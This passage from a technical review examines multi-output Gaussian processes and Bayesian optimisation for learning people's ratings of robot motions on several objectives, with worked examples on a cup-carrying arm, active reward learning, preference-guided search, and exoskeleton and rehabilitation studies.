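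With these likelihoods, the updated distribution of the hidden values is no longer normal, so the formulas for the mean and variance no longer apply exactly. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues used variational inference, which looks for a normal distribution close to the updated one.

They compared their joint model with separate models on four datasets, none of which contained ordinal ratings. The table shows the negative log of the probability that each model assigned to unseen data, so lower values are better.

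| Data | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial data with a gap in one output | 0.325 | 0.405 |
| Phone records: at home, distance from home, use of WhatsApp | 0.137 | 0.149 |
| London homes: flat or house, sale price | 0.164 | 0.173 |
| Medical records: sex, age | 0.019 | 0.019 |

The first test most closely resembles the problem of missing ratings. The researchers generated a numerical output and a yes-or-no output, then removed all 150 yes-or-no observations from one stretch of the input range. The joint model used the numerical output to fill the gap, and its advantage was far larger than the margin of error. On the phone and housing data, the advantage was about the size of the margin of error. Within the phone total, the joint model was better on the two outputs that concerned location but slightly worse on WhatsApp use (0.054 compared with 0.052), a difference well within the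 margin of error.

### The cost of a joint model

Exact prediction requires inverting the covariance matrix, or an equivalent calculation, and the work grows with the cube of the number of ratings. For 1,000 motions rated on two objectives, a joint model has 2,000 ratings and needs about four times as much computing as two separate models with 1,000 ratings each. With five objectives, it needs about 25 times as much as five separate models. The difference hardly matters for the few hundred ratings one person might give, but it matters if thousands of motions have scores from clocks and sensors.

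A common remedy summarises the functions by their values at *m* chosen inputs, called inducing points. The main computation for *N* ratings then grows with Nm² instead of N³. Moreno-Muñoz and colleagues used 100 inducing points for a training set of 20,000 homes. For one output of that size, N³ is 8 trillion and Nm² is 200 million. The summary loses detail if there are too few points, and the loss may be worst for an objective that changes abruptly between similar motions.

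Yang and Buettner (2021), in *Multi-output Gaussian Processes for Uncertainty-aware Recommender Systems*, used inducing points to predict how people would rate items such as products. They multiplied a kernel that measures the similarity between users by one that measures the similarity between items. A full model of every possible rating would be impractical, since 1,000 users and 1,000 items give a million ratings. Training only on the ratings that people had given let the method handle very large datasets. Its accuracy was competitive with that of other recommender systems, and it provided a useful estimate of each prediction's uncertainty.

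### Evidence from robots

No published study seems to fit a multi-output Gaussian process to people's separate ratings of a robot on several objectives, let alone objectives of unequal priority, so the evidence for joint models is indirect. Work on closely related problems uses a separate model for each objective. *Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* fits independent Gaussian processes, even though measurements and feedback from the wearer are hard to collect. *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2025) does the same and mentions a multi-output model as an alternative.

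The recommender system shows that a coregionalised model can handle sparse human ratings. But that model shares information between users and between items, while a robot would have to share it between objectives.

The other evidence comes from robot dynamics, from predicting the torque that each joint needs for a given movement. Chai used data from a real Sarcos arm with seven joints. The model predicted the torque at the first joint from the positions, speeds and accelerations of all seven joints, 21 numbers in total. It had 2,048 measurements of that torque and could also use 2,048 measurements from one other joint, taken at separately sampled moments. The error is the mean squared error divided by the variance of the torque, averaged over ten repetitions.

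| Training data | Estimated correlation | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 from the first joint | – | 0.0289 |
| The same, plus 2,048 from the fourth joint | 0.60 | 0.0269 |
| The same, plus 2,048 from the third joint | −0.50 | 0.0279 |
| The same, plus 2,048 from the fifth joint | −0.08 | 0.0284 |
| 4,096 from the first joint | – | 0.0198 |

Each of the six joints other than the first reduced the error, but never by much more than the error's standard deviation across the repetitions (about 0.0015). The fourth joint helped most, reducing the error by 7%, while doubling the measurements from the first joint reduced it by 31%.

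Chai's theory gives a rough upper limit for such gains. If a share π of the data comes from the other output, the joint model can reduce the average error by at most about ρ²π. For the fourth joint this is 0.60² × 0.5, or 18%, so the actual gain was less than half the limit. For the arm with 1,000 times and 50 care ratings, ρ²π would be 0.64 × 0.95, or 61%. The theory assumes equal noise on both outputs and a correctly specified model, so a real gain would probably be smaller. Still, predictions of care could improve much more than those of the Sarcos torque did, because care ratings are scarcer and the assumed correlation is stronger.

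An earlier experiment had a more favourable setting. Chai, Williams and colleagues, in *Multi-task Gaussian Process Learning of Robot Inverse Dynamics*, simulated a Puma 560 arm that carried different loads along figure-of-eight paths. Each load had training data from one trajectory that all the loads shared and one that was its own. For each joint, the researchers linked the torques for 14 loads with a coregionalisation matrix and compared the result with three alternatives:

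- a separate Gaussian process for each load
- separate processes that shared the parameters of their kernel
- one process for the pooled data, which ignored the differences between loads

The joint model did best in almost every case. It helped most on trajectories that the arm had not run with the load being tested, where missing data should matter most. For most joints, sharing only the kernel's parameters was second best, ahead of fully separate models. Some of the benefit of joint modelling therefore comes from having more data to estimate the length-scales rather than from the correlations.

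Pooling corresponds to a coregionalisation matrix filled with ones. In the cup example, it would treat quickness and care as a single objective. Pooling worked nearly as well as the multi-output model for the first joint of the Puma, where the torque hardly depended on the load, but it would be useless for two conflicting objectives.

The Puma's physics also made it well suited to sharing information across loads. For each joint, the torque under any load is a weighted sum of at most 11 functions common to all loads, which matches the structure of the model. A person's judgements of quickness and care may not have this structure.

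Robotics researchers more often use Gaussian processes to represent the motion itself. Franzese's doctoral dissertation on robot manipulation, for example, combines them with learning from demonstrations. In a model of this kind, the input might be time and the outputs the joint positions, so a coregionalisation matrix would describe how the joints move together, not what people think of the motion. In the rating model, the input is a whole motion and the outputs are its values on the objectives. Success in modelling motion is weak evidence that the method will work for ratings, because positions and torques come from precise sensors, while ratings come from people whose standards vary.

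### Why the correlations don't set priorities

The coregionalisation matrix describes how the objectives vary together across motions, not how much an owner values each one, so owners with different priorities can use the same matrix and predictions. After the quickness score of 1, the joint model predicted 0.8 for the motion's quickness and −0.64 for its care. An owner who puts 80% of the weight on care and 20% on quickness would score the motion at 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × (−0.64) = −0.35, which is worse than an average motion. Reversing the weights gives a score of 0.51.

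A large variance in B shows only that the motions differ widely on an objective, not that the objective is important. If the designer multiplies every score for care by 4 to give it more influence, the variance for care in B rises by a factor of 16, but its correlation with quickness stays at −0.8. Once the model has refitted the noise as well, its predictions for care are four times as large and those for quickness don't change. The multiplication then acts as an ordinary weight when the designer adds the predictions together, but it doesn't make the predictions for care more accurate.

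A joint model can correct some imbalanced learning, where learning of care lags behind the other objectives because its ratings are few or noisy. A scalarisation is still needed to set the priorities among the objectives. The joint model also can't replace examples of careful motions if the arm has never made one.

### When a learned conflict is false

Sharing information between objectives can also spread mistakes. Suppose all the early quick motions were also careless, because the arm had not yet learned to accelerate smoothly. The model learns a correlation of −0.8 between quickness and carefulness. Later the arm finds a motion that is both quick and careful, with a true value of 1 on each objective. A clock gives it a quickness score of 1.

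The joint model predicts −0.64 for its care, with a standard deviation of 0.70, so the true value is 2.3 standard deviations away. A separate model would predict 0 with a standard deviation of 1, a prediction that is closer to the true value and less certain. With the learned correlation, the joint model predicts that fewer than 1 motion in 10,000 will be at least one standard deviation above average in both quickness and care. If the two were independent, it would predict about 1 in 40.

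One rating for care doesn't fully correct the error. If a person gives the motion a care score of 1, with a noise variance of 0.25, the joint model raises its prediction to 0.44, while a separate model raises its prediction to 0.80. After three such scores, they predict 0.76 and 0.92. It is worse if nobody rates the motion. A robot searching for careful motions may discard this one because the model predicts that it is careless, and the false correlation will then remain.

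A small set of ratings can easily suggest a conflict between objectives. The cup motions A to D, with scores of (1, 5), (2, 3), (5, 1) and (1, 3), have a correlation of −0.86 between quickness and care. But with only four motions, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.00 to 0.57, so the data don't establish that the objectives conflict.

The conflict may also be real in only some situations. In Hynninen and Kyrki's stopping tests, keeping the water level took extra time at one point of the path but hardly any at another. A single coregionalisation matrix would average these two cases. The model could also miss a conflict. If the arm always puts care first and moves slowly, a little extra speed may not reduce care within that range. The model would then learn a correlation near zero and underestimate the spills at higher speeds.

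A halo effect in the ratings can also create a false correlation. The standard model assumes that the errors in the two ratings are independent, so the halo effect may appear in the fitted model as a real link between quickness and care. A designer can allow the errors to be correlated and ask the person to rate some motions again on another day. Because a motion's true values stay the same, the repeat ratings help separate them from the effect of a passing mood.

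A designer can also make the model less certain about the correlation. Suppose −0.8 and 0 seem equally likely before the quickness score is observed. The score by itself gives no evidence about the correlation, so the two values remain equally likely, and the combined prediction for care is −0.32 with a variance of 0.85. The model now transfers half as much from quickness to care, and its prediction is much less certain. As people rate more motions on both objectives, the evidence will favour one correlation over the other.

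The designer can use held-back ratings to test whether sharing helps on each objective, and should keep a separate model wherever the joint one predicts worse. These ratings must include motions that are unusually quick for how careful they are. If the robot never shows people motions it expects to be quick and careless, the test will leave out the cases where a false conflict causes harm.

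## Choosing which behaviour to try and rate next

If a person will rate only 50 of the 1,000 motions a robot arm has made with a cup, the choice matters because 50 slow motions would reveal little about fast ones. A Gaussian process can guide the choice because it gives each unrated motion both a predicted value and an uncertainty. Bayesian optimisation combines these two numbers into a score using a formula called an acquisition function. The robot tries the option with the highest score, collects a rating, refits the model and chooses again.

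### Promising motions and uncertain ones

Suppose the best motion so far has a value of f* = 1, in standard deviations above the average. The robot is considering motion P, with a predicted value of 1.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and motion Q, with a predicted value of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1. Three common acquisition functions are

probability of improvement = Φ(z)
expected improvement = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z)
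upper confidence bound = μ + κσ

Here μ and σ are the predicted value and its standard deviation, z = (μ − f*)/σ, φ is the height of the standard normal curve, and κ sets how much the robot favours uncertain options.

| Acquisition function | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 0.84 | 0.42 |
| Expected improvement | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Upper confidence bound, κ = 2 | 1.3 | 2.8 |

The first function picks P, which is very likely to be slightly better than the current best. The other two pick Q, which is less likely to be better but could be much better.

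### Active reward learning

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation needs a rating for every trial. In 2014, Daniel, Viering and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning*, described a way for a robot to practise many times and ask an expert about only a few attempts. A Gaussian process predicts the expert's rating from a few measured features of the motion, called its outcome. The method works as follows:

1. The robot makes a batch of attempts with its current policy and records the outcome of each.
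2. The acquisition function picks the most useful outcome from those the robot has produced.
3. If the expert hasn't rated that outcome and the model is uncertain enough about it, the robot repeats the motion, the expert rates it, and the algorithm refits the model and returns to step 2.
4. Otherwise the questions stop, the policy improves using the predicted rewards, and the robot returns to step 1.

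The robot can only request ratings of outcomes it has already produced, because it doesn't know how to produce others. It requests a rating when σ/√β > λ, where σ is the standard deviation of the prediction, β is the variance of the noise in the ratings and λ is a threshold. With β = 0.25, a motion unlike any rated one might have σ = 1 and a ratio of 2. A single rating would lower σ to 0.45 and the ratio to 0.9. With λ = 1.3, the robot would therefore request only one rating of that motion.

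On a simulated arm with five joints, the acquisition functions led to similar final performance but needed different numbers of ratings. The upper confidence bound needed many, while the probability of improvement needed the fewest and performed slightly worse. Raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings needed but moderately reduced performance. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation on the 100 numbers that defined the arm's motion had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

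They then used the method to teach a real five-fingered hand to pick up a small box weighted with metal bars. The hand had no camera, and the reward model received only the forces at the fingertips. An expert rated grasps from −1,000 to 1,000. In each of three runs, the hand made 150 attempts and learned to lift the box securely without turning it. The first run needed 6 ratings and the second needed 12. In the third, a thumb joint failed after about 80 attempts, so the hand had to find a new grasp. The forces in this grasp were unlike any the expert had rated, so the model's uncertainty rose and the robot requested more ratings, for a total of 27.

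With a hand-written reward for total grip force, the hand also learned to pick up the box, but not to keep it in its original orientation. The hand later learned to grasp a wooden pestle using the ratings from the first run, without any new ones. These results show that a few ratings can be enough when the features are well chosen. However, the researchers themselves served as the experts, and each rating combined grip security with the box's orientation. The model had a single output, so it could not have been used to request ratings of orientation alone.

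A rating can improve the reward model without changing what the robot does. Once an arm reliably carries a cup slowly, for example, it gains little from a better estimate of how bad a wild early motion was. The next year, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues, in *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, proposed choosing questions by their expected effect on the policy:

EPD(o) = E[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

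For each outcome *o*, the algorithm takes hypothetical ratings somewhat above and below the predicted one and computes the policy π* that would result from each. It then compares each π* with π̃, the policy that would result without a new rating, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The robot requests a rating only if the average divergence exceeds a threshold.

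On the simulated arm, this achieved about the same reward as the probability of improvement but needed fewer ratings, because requests for ratings stopped once the policy had settled. It needed fewer than half as many ratings on a simulated task in which the robot had to swing a pendulum upright. A real robot learned the pendulum task in three runs with an average of about eight ratings.

### Measuring improvement on several objectives

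With two objectives, there is no single best value to improve on. One solution is to measure the area that the Pareto front covers. Each motion covers the rectangle between its scores and a reference point, and overlapping areas count once. This measure is called the hypervolume because it extends to volumes with three objectives and to higher dimensions with more than three.

With the reference point at (0, 0), motion A, which scores 1 for quickness and 5 for care, covers an area of 5. Motion B (2, 3) adds 3, and motion C (5, 1) adds another 3, for a total of 11. A new motion rated (3, 3) would raise the total to 13, so its hypervolume improvement is 2. A motion rated (2, 2) would add nothing because B dominates it.

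Expected hypervolume improvement averages this gain over the model's predicted distribution of scores. Suppose one untried motion will certainly score (3, 3), while another is equally likely to score (4, 4) or (1, 1). The second has a lower average score, but its expected improvement is 3.5, because (4, 4) would add 7 and (1, 1) would add nothing. The robot should therefore try the second motion.

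This calculation also depends on whether the designer models the objectives jointly. Suppose the model specifies only that the motion's quickness is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and that its care is too.

| Assumed relation between the scores | Possible scores | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Always equal | (1, 1), (4, 4) | 3.5 |
| Independent | (1, 1), (1, 4), (4, 1), (4, 4) | 1.75 |
| Always opposite | (1, 4), (4, 1) | 0 |

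In the last row, A dominates one possibility and C dominates the other, so there would be no reason for the robot to try the motion. This avoids a wasted trial if the conflict is real. If the conflict is false, separate models are safer because they still leave a reason to try the motion.

Doubling every quickness score, along with the reference point, doubles every area, so the same motion wins. The choice of reference point can matter a great deal. With (1, 1), the lowest possible ratings, A and C would cover no area and B would account for the total area of 2. The robot would then get no credit for motions that are excellent on one objective and rated 1 on the other.

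### Aiming at the part of the front a person prefers

Hypervolume increases with progress anywhere along the front, even on trade-offs the owner would never choose. Someone who wants a careful robot gains little from trials that make motion C slightly faster. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that learns the person's priorities during the search and uses them to choose trials. The method models each objective with a separate Gaussian process, though the researchers note a multi-output one would also work.

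For the cup, their model of the person's utility would be

U = min(quickness/w, care/(1 − w))

A higher *w* means the person requires more quickness relative to care. With w = 0.5, the utilities of A, B and C are 2, 4 and 2, so B wins. A wins when *w* is below 1/4, and C wins when it is above 2/3.

The method learns *w* by having the person either compare two sets of scores or say which objective most needs to improve. The researchers call the second kind of question an improvement request. For B, the utility is the smaller of 2/w and 3/(1 − w), so it rises only if the smaller term does. If the person asks for more quickness, *w* is probably above 0.4, and if they ask for more care, it is probably below.

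Some questions reveal more than others. If every value of *w* from 0 to 1 is equally likely and people answer without error, asking about B gives 0.97 bits of information. Asking about A gives only 0.65 bits, because A is so slow that most people would ask for more quickness. The method chooses the question with the highest mutual information:

information = H(answer) − average over *w* of H(answer given *w*)

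H is the entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answer is. The second term lowers the score of questions whose answers would be unpredictable even if the person's priorities were known, such as a choice between two equally good motions.

To choose the next trial, the method draws many plausible sets of weights and scores, calculates how much each candidate would improve on the best option so far for each draw, and averages the results. Once the answers suggest that the owner mostly wants careful motions, fast and careless ones get low scores and the robot stops trying them.

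Ozaki and colleagues tested the method on mathematical functions and on tuning image and data classifiers, with up to ten objectives. In these tests, it generally reached preferred solutions in fewer trials than methods that searched the whole front, including expected hypervolume improvement. The method usually did about as well as a version given the preferences from the start, although that version was better with ten objectives. They didn't run expected hypervolume improvement on the ten-objective problem because it was too hard to compute.

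The tests favoured the method because programs gave all the answers, and their preferences followed the same formula as the model. Real people may judge motions differently or change their minds. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference* (2025) also argues that this kind of feedback may not fully support people who want to explore a particular region of trade-offs. Its method lets them set soft and hard bounds on the objectives. For the cup, a person might require at least 3 for care (the hard bound) but hope for 4 (the soft bound). A user study tested this method outside robotics, on choosing AI-generated images for educational magazine covers.

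All these methods assume that the robot can get a score for each objective. *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (Astudillo, 2025) describes a method that learns from comparisons instead. The method outperformed several alternatives in simulations of exoskeleton tuning and driving, and it provably converges with enough questions.

### Asking about one objective at a time

The robot can also choose which objective to ask about. Suppose it models quickness and care separately, each with a starting variance of 1, and each rating has a noise variance of 0.25. After a motion receives one quickness rating and no care rating, the variance is 0.20 for quickness and still 1 for care. A robot that asks about the objective it is most uncertain about will therefore ask for a care rating, which lowers that variance to 0.20. Repeating this across motions gradually corrects a shortage of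 care ratings.

In a joint model with a correlation of −0.8 between quickness and care, the quickness score has already lowered the variance for care to 0.49. Asking about care is still the better choice, but the expected gain is smaller than with separate models.

The best question can change if the robot only needs to predict the owner's overall score. If quickness and care have separate models and quickness has weight *w*, the variance of that score is w² times the variance for quickness plus (1 − w)² times the variance for care.

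| Next question | Variance if care counts for 80% | Variance if care counts for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.17 |
| Care | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Quickness again | 0.64 | 0.11 |

If care has a weight of only 20%, a second quickness rating is more useful than a first care rating. Asking about quickness again is efficient if the weights are right. But if the robot has wrongly inferred that spills matter little to its owner, it will keep asking about quickness and won't learn about care. A designer can guard against this by reserving a minimum number of questions for each objective.

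If the arm has never carried the cup carefully, choosing among its past motions can't help. It has to try new ones, or simulate them as Merker and colleagues did.

### Comfort and effort in an exoskeleton

*Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* describes a test of a powered exoskeleton that assisted the wearer's hips. The two objectives were to reduce the energy the wearer used in walking and to increase comfort. The researchers estimated energy use from the wearer's breath, and the wearer rated comfort from 1 to 5 on a tablet. The researchers modelled each objective with a separate Gaussian process and treated the comfort ratings as ordinary numbers.

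The algorithm adjusted three settings: the strength of assistance in each of two directions and the delay before it began. For each trial, it drew random weights for the two objectives and combined their rescaled scores u₁ and u₂ using a version of Chebyshev scalarisation:

s = min(w₁u₁, w₂u₂) + 0.05(w₁u₁ + w₂u₂)

It then chose the settings with the highest expected improvement in *s*. Because the weights changed each time, one trial might give more weight to comfort and the next to energy, and together the trials explored the front. This is simpler than calculating the expected hypervolume improvement.

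Three people, aged about 25 on average, each did 24 three-minute trials on a treadmill, the first three with random settings. The researchers chose 24 trials because simulations suggested that this would give useful results without exhausting people. In those simulations, the method approximated the true front better and in fewer trials than an evolutionary algorithm, although it had more difficulty with four settings than with three.

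A reliable energy estimate took the whole three minutes, while a comfort rating took only moments. The tablet therefore displayed a prompt for a comfort rating once a minute, and people could rate once or use the other two prompts to revise their rating. The model could handle different numbers of scores for the two objectives. The prompts followed a fixed schedule, so the algorithm chose the settings but not which objective to measure.

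To validate the results, the researchers picked three settings from each person's predicted Pareto front and three from the opposite front, where the model predicted that walking would be both uncomfortable and tiring. Each person then walked with all six settings in random order, spending five minutes on each.

| Person | Hypervolume, predicted best | Hypervolume, predicted worst | Pairs in the predicted order |
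|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.02 | 1.30 | 6 of 6 |
| 2 | 1.55 | 0.37 | 6 of 6 |
| 3 | 1.02 | 0.13 | 5 of 6 |

The hypervolumes can't be compared between people because each person had a different reference point. Beating the settings that the model expected to be worst is also an easy test. The study didn't compare the chosen settings with a standard controller or with settings found by random search.

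The order of the settings on the front is stronger evidence. The model ranked three settings on two objectives for each of three people, and five of the six rankings were entirely correct. Random guessing would get at least five right less than once in 1,000 attempts. But two of the three settings came from opposite ends of the front, where differences should be easiest to predict.

People's trade-offs between comfort and energy use differed substantially. The third participant was most comfortable with the exoskeleton switched off but used the least energy with nearly the strongest assistance in one direction. The first participant, who had worn the device before, found strong assistance both comfortable and efficient. Nobody did well with a long delay. Three participants are too few to show whether experience explains the difference, but the results support fitting a separate Pareto front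 for each person.

### Performance and challenge in rehabilitation

In *Human-in-the-Loop Pareto Optimization*, Tolasa and Patoglu (2026) studied a different trade-off. When a robot helps someone practise a movement, more help usually improves performance but makes the task less challenging. Too much help can lead people to rely on the robot, and too little can discourage them. Their method measures performance with a score and uses people's judgements to learn how challenging the task feels.

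*Bayesian Optimization Strategies for Human-in-the-Loop Systems* (Tolasa, 2024) gives an earlier account, from a study of 20 healthy people. In each 25-second game, they used a joystick to balance a pendulum on a moving cart while the joystick guided their hand with adjustable force. Afterwards, they rated the game easy, moderate or hard and compared it with the previous one. One Gaussian process predicted the game score, and another used both the ratings and the comparisons to predict the perceived challenge.

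To choose the next level of help, the method calculates an upper confidence bound for each objective at each level and keeps the levels on the Pareto front of these bounds. From these, it picks the level with the largest product of the two standard deviations. For example, levels with standard deviations of (0.9, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5) have products of 0.18 and 0.25, so it picks the second. This rule would work poorly for the cup if a clock had already timed every motion, because the standard deviation for quickness would be almost zero, making the product almost zero even for motions whose care was completely unknown. Adding the two variances instead would avoid the problem.

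The method estimated each person's trade-off from ten games, which took about six and a half minutes. One group then trained with levels of help that kept both performance and challenge between 40% and 80% of that person's range. The other group trained with a common method that reduced the help after two successes in a row and increased it after a failure.

After 20 training games, the groups' scores without help had risen by 37.5% and 36.7%, with no significant difference between them. Each gain was statistically significant, but the test had 29 degrees of freedom for a group of about ten people, so it seems to have treated each person's three test games as independent. That would overstate the certainty. The first group improved more when playing with help, especially at levels from 40% to 90%, but Tolasa doesn't report a significance test for this.

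The trade-off curves were more clearly useful for measuring progress. One person's worst performance hardly changed after training, but their score now rose sharply at about 50% help, down from about 70%. A test without help would have missed that improvement. Tolasa and Patoglu suggest using such curves for patients who can't yet do a task unaided, and for comparing people who need different amounts of help.

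Another part of the 2024 thesis uses multi-task Gaussian processes to transfer results between rehabilitation exercises, where the objectives are the person's effort and comfort. After finding the trade-off for one exercise, the method uses the similarity between movements to speed up the search for the next. This shares information between tasks, whereas a joint model of quickness and care would share it between objectives.

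### People who tire and adapt

Standard Bayesian optimisation assumes that the same behaviour would always get the same rating, apart from random noise. People tire, get used to a device and become more skilled, so this assumption often fails. Suppose someone's comfort ratings rise by 0.05 points per trial only because the exoskeleton feels more familiar. They would rate the same settings 1.15 points higher on trial 24 than on trial 1. The algorithm tends to test the settings it predicts are best late in the session, so those settings may look better than they are because the wearer has had more practice. Fatigue could instead make good settings look bad.

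*Human-in-the-loop Optimisation in Robot-assisted Gait Training* (2025) tested an evolutionary algorithm that kept adjusting a robot's stiffness during walking training with six people. People's variability and their adaptation to the robot may have hidden any effect of these adjustments on performance. The study recommends changing the length of trials, refining the performance measures and reducing bias from fatigue.

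The usual reply is that efficient methods finish before people get too tired. *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization* (2026) makes this argument for older people and rehabilitation patients, who find long sessions especially tiring. Tolasa's brief sessions support the argument. It is weaker for the exoskeleton study of comfort and energy, whose sessions lasted three to four hours including validation. Short sessions also do little about people adapting to a device, which may happen fastest when the device is new.

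The exoskeleton researchers acknowledge that their model assumes fixed objectives, and leave adaptation, fatigue and changing preferences to future work. Their validation partly addresses this limitation, because people tried the settings in random order at the end, and a steady drift in comfort would be unlikely to produce the predicted ranking. But all the tests took place in one session, so they don't show whether the same settings would suit the person a week later.

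Tolasa and Patoglu measure learning by estimating the trade-off before and after training and interpreting the difference as progress. This requires people to change little during each set of ten games and to keep the same standard for "hard". If someone starts calling a hard game "moderate" because they have seen harder ones, the estimated trade-off will change even if their skill hasn't improved.

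A designer could check for drift by repeating an early trial near the end, or include time in the model by multiplying the kernel by

exp(−(t − t′)² / (2ℓ²))

Here *t* and *t′* are the numbers of two trials, and ℓ sets how quickly old ratings lose relevance. With ℓ = 20, a rating from 20 trials ago has 61% of its original covariance with a new one. The model can follow a changing preference, but it learns less from old ratings and may need more trials, which would tire people further. The participants in the exoskeleton and pendulum studies were mostly in their twenties, so patients may need shorter sessions than those participants did.
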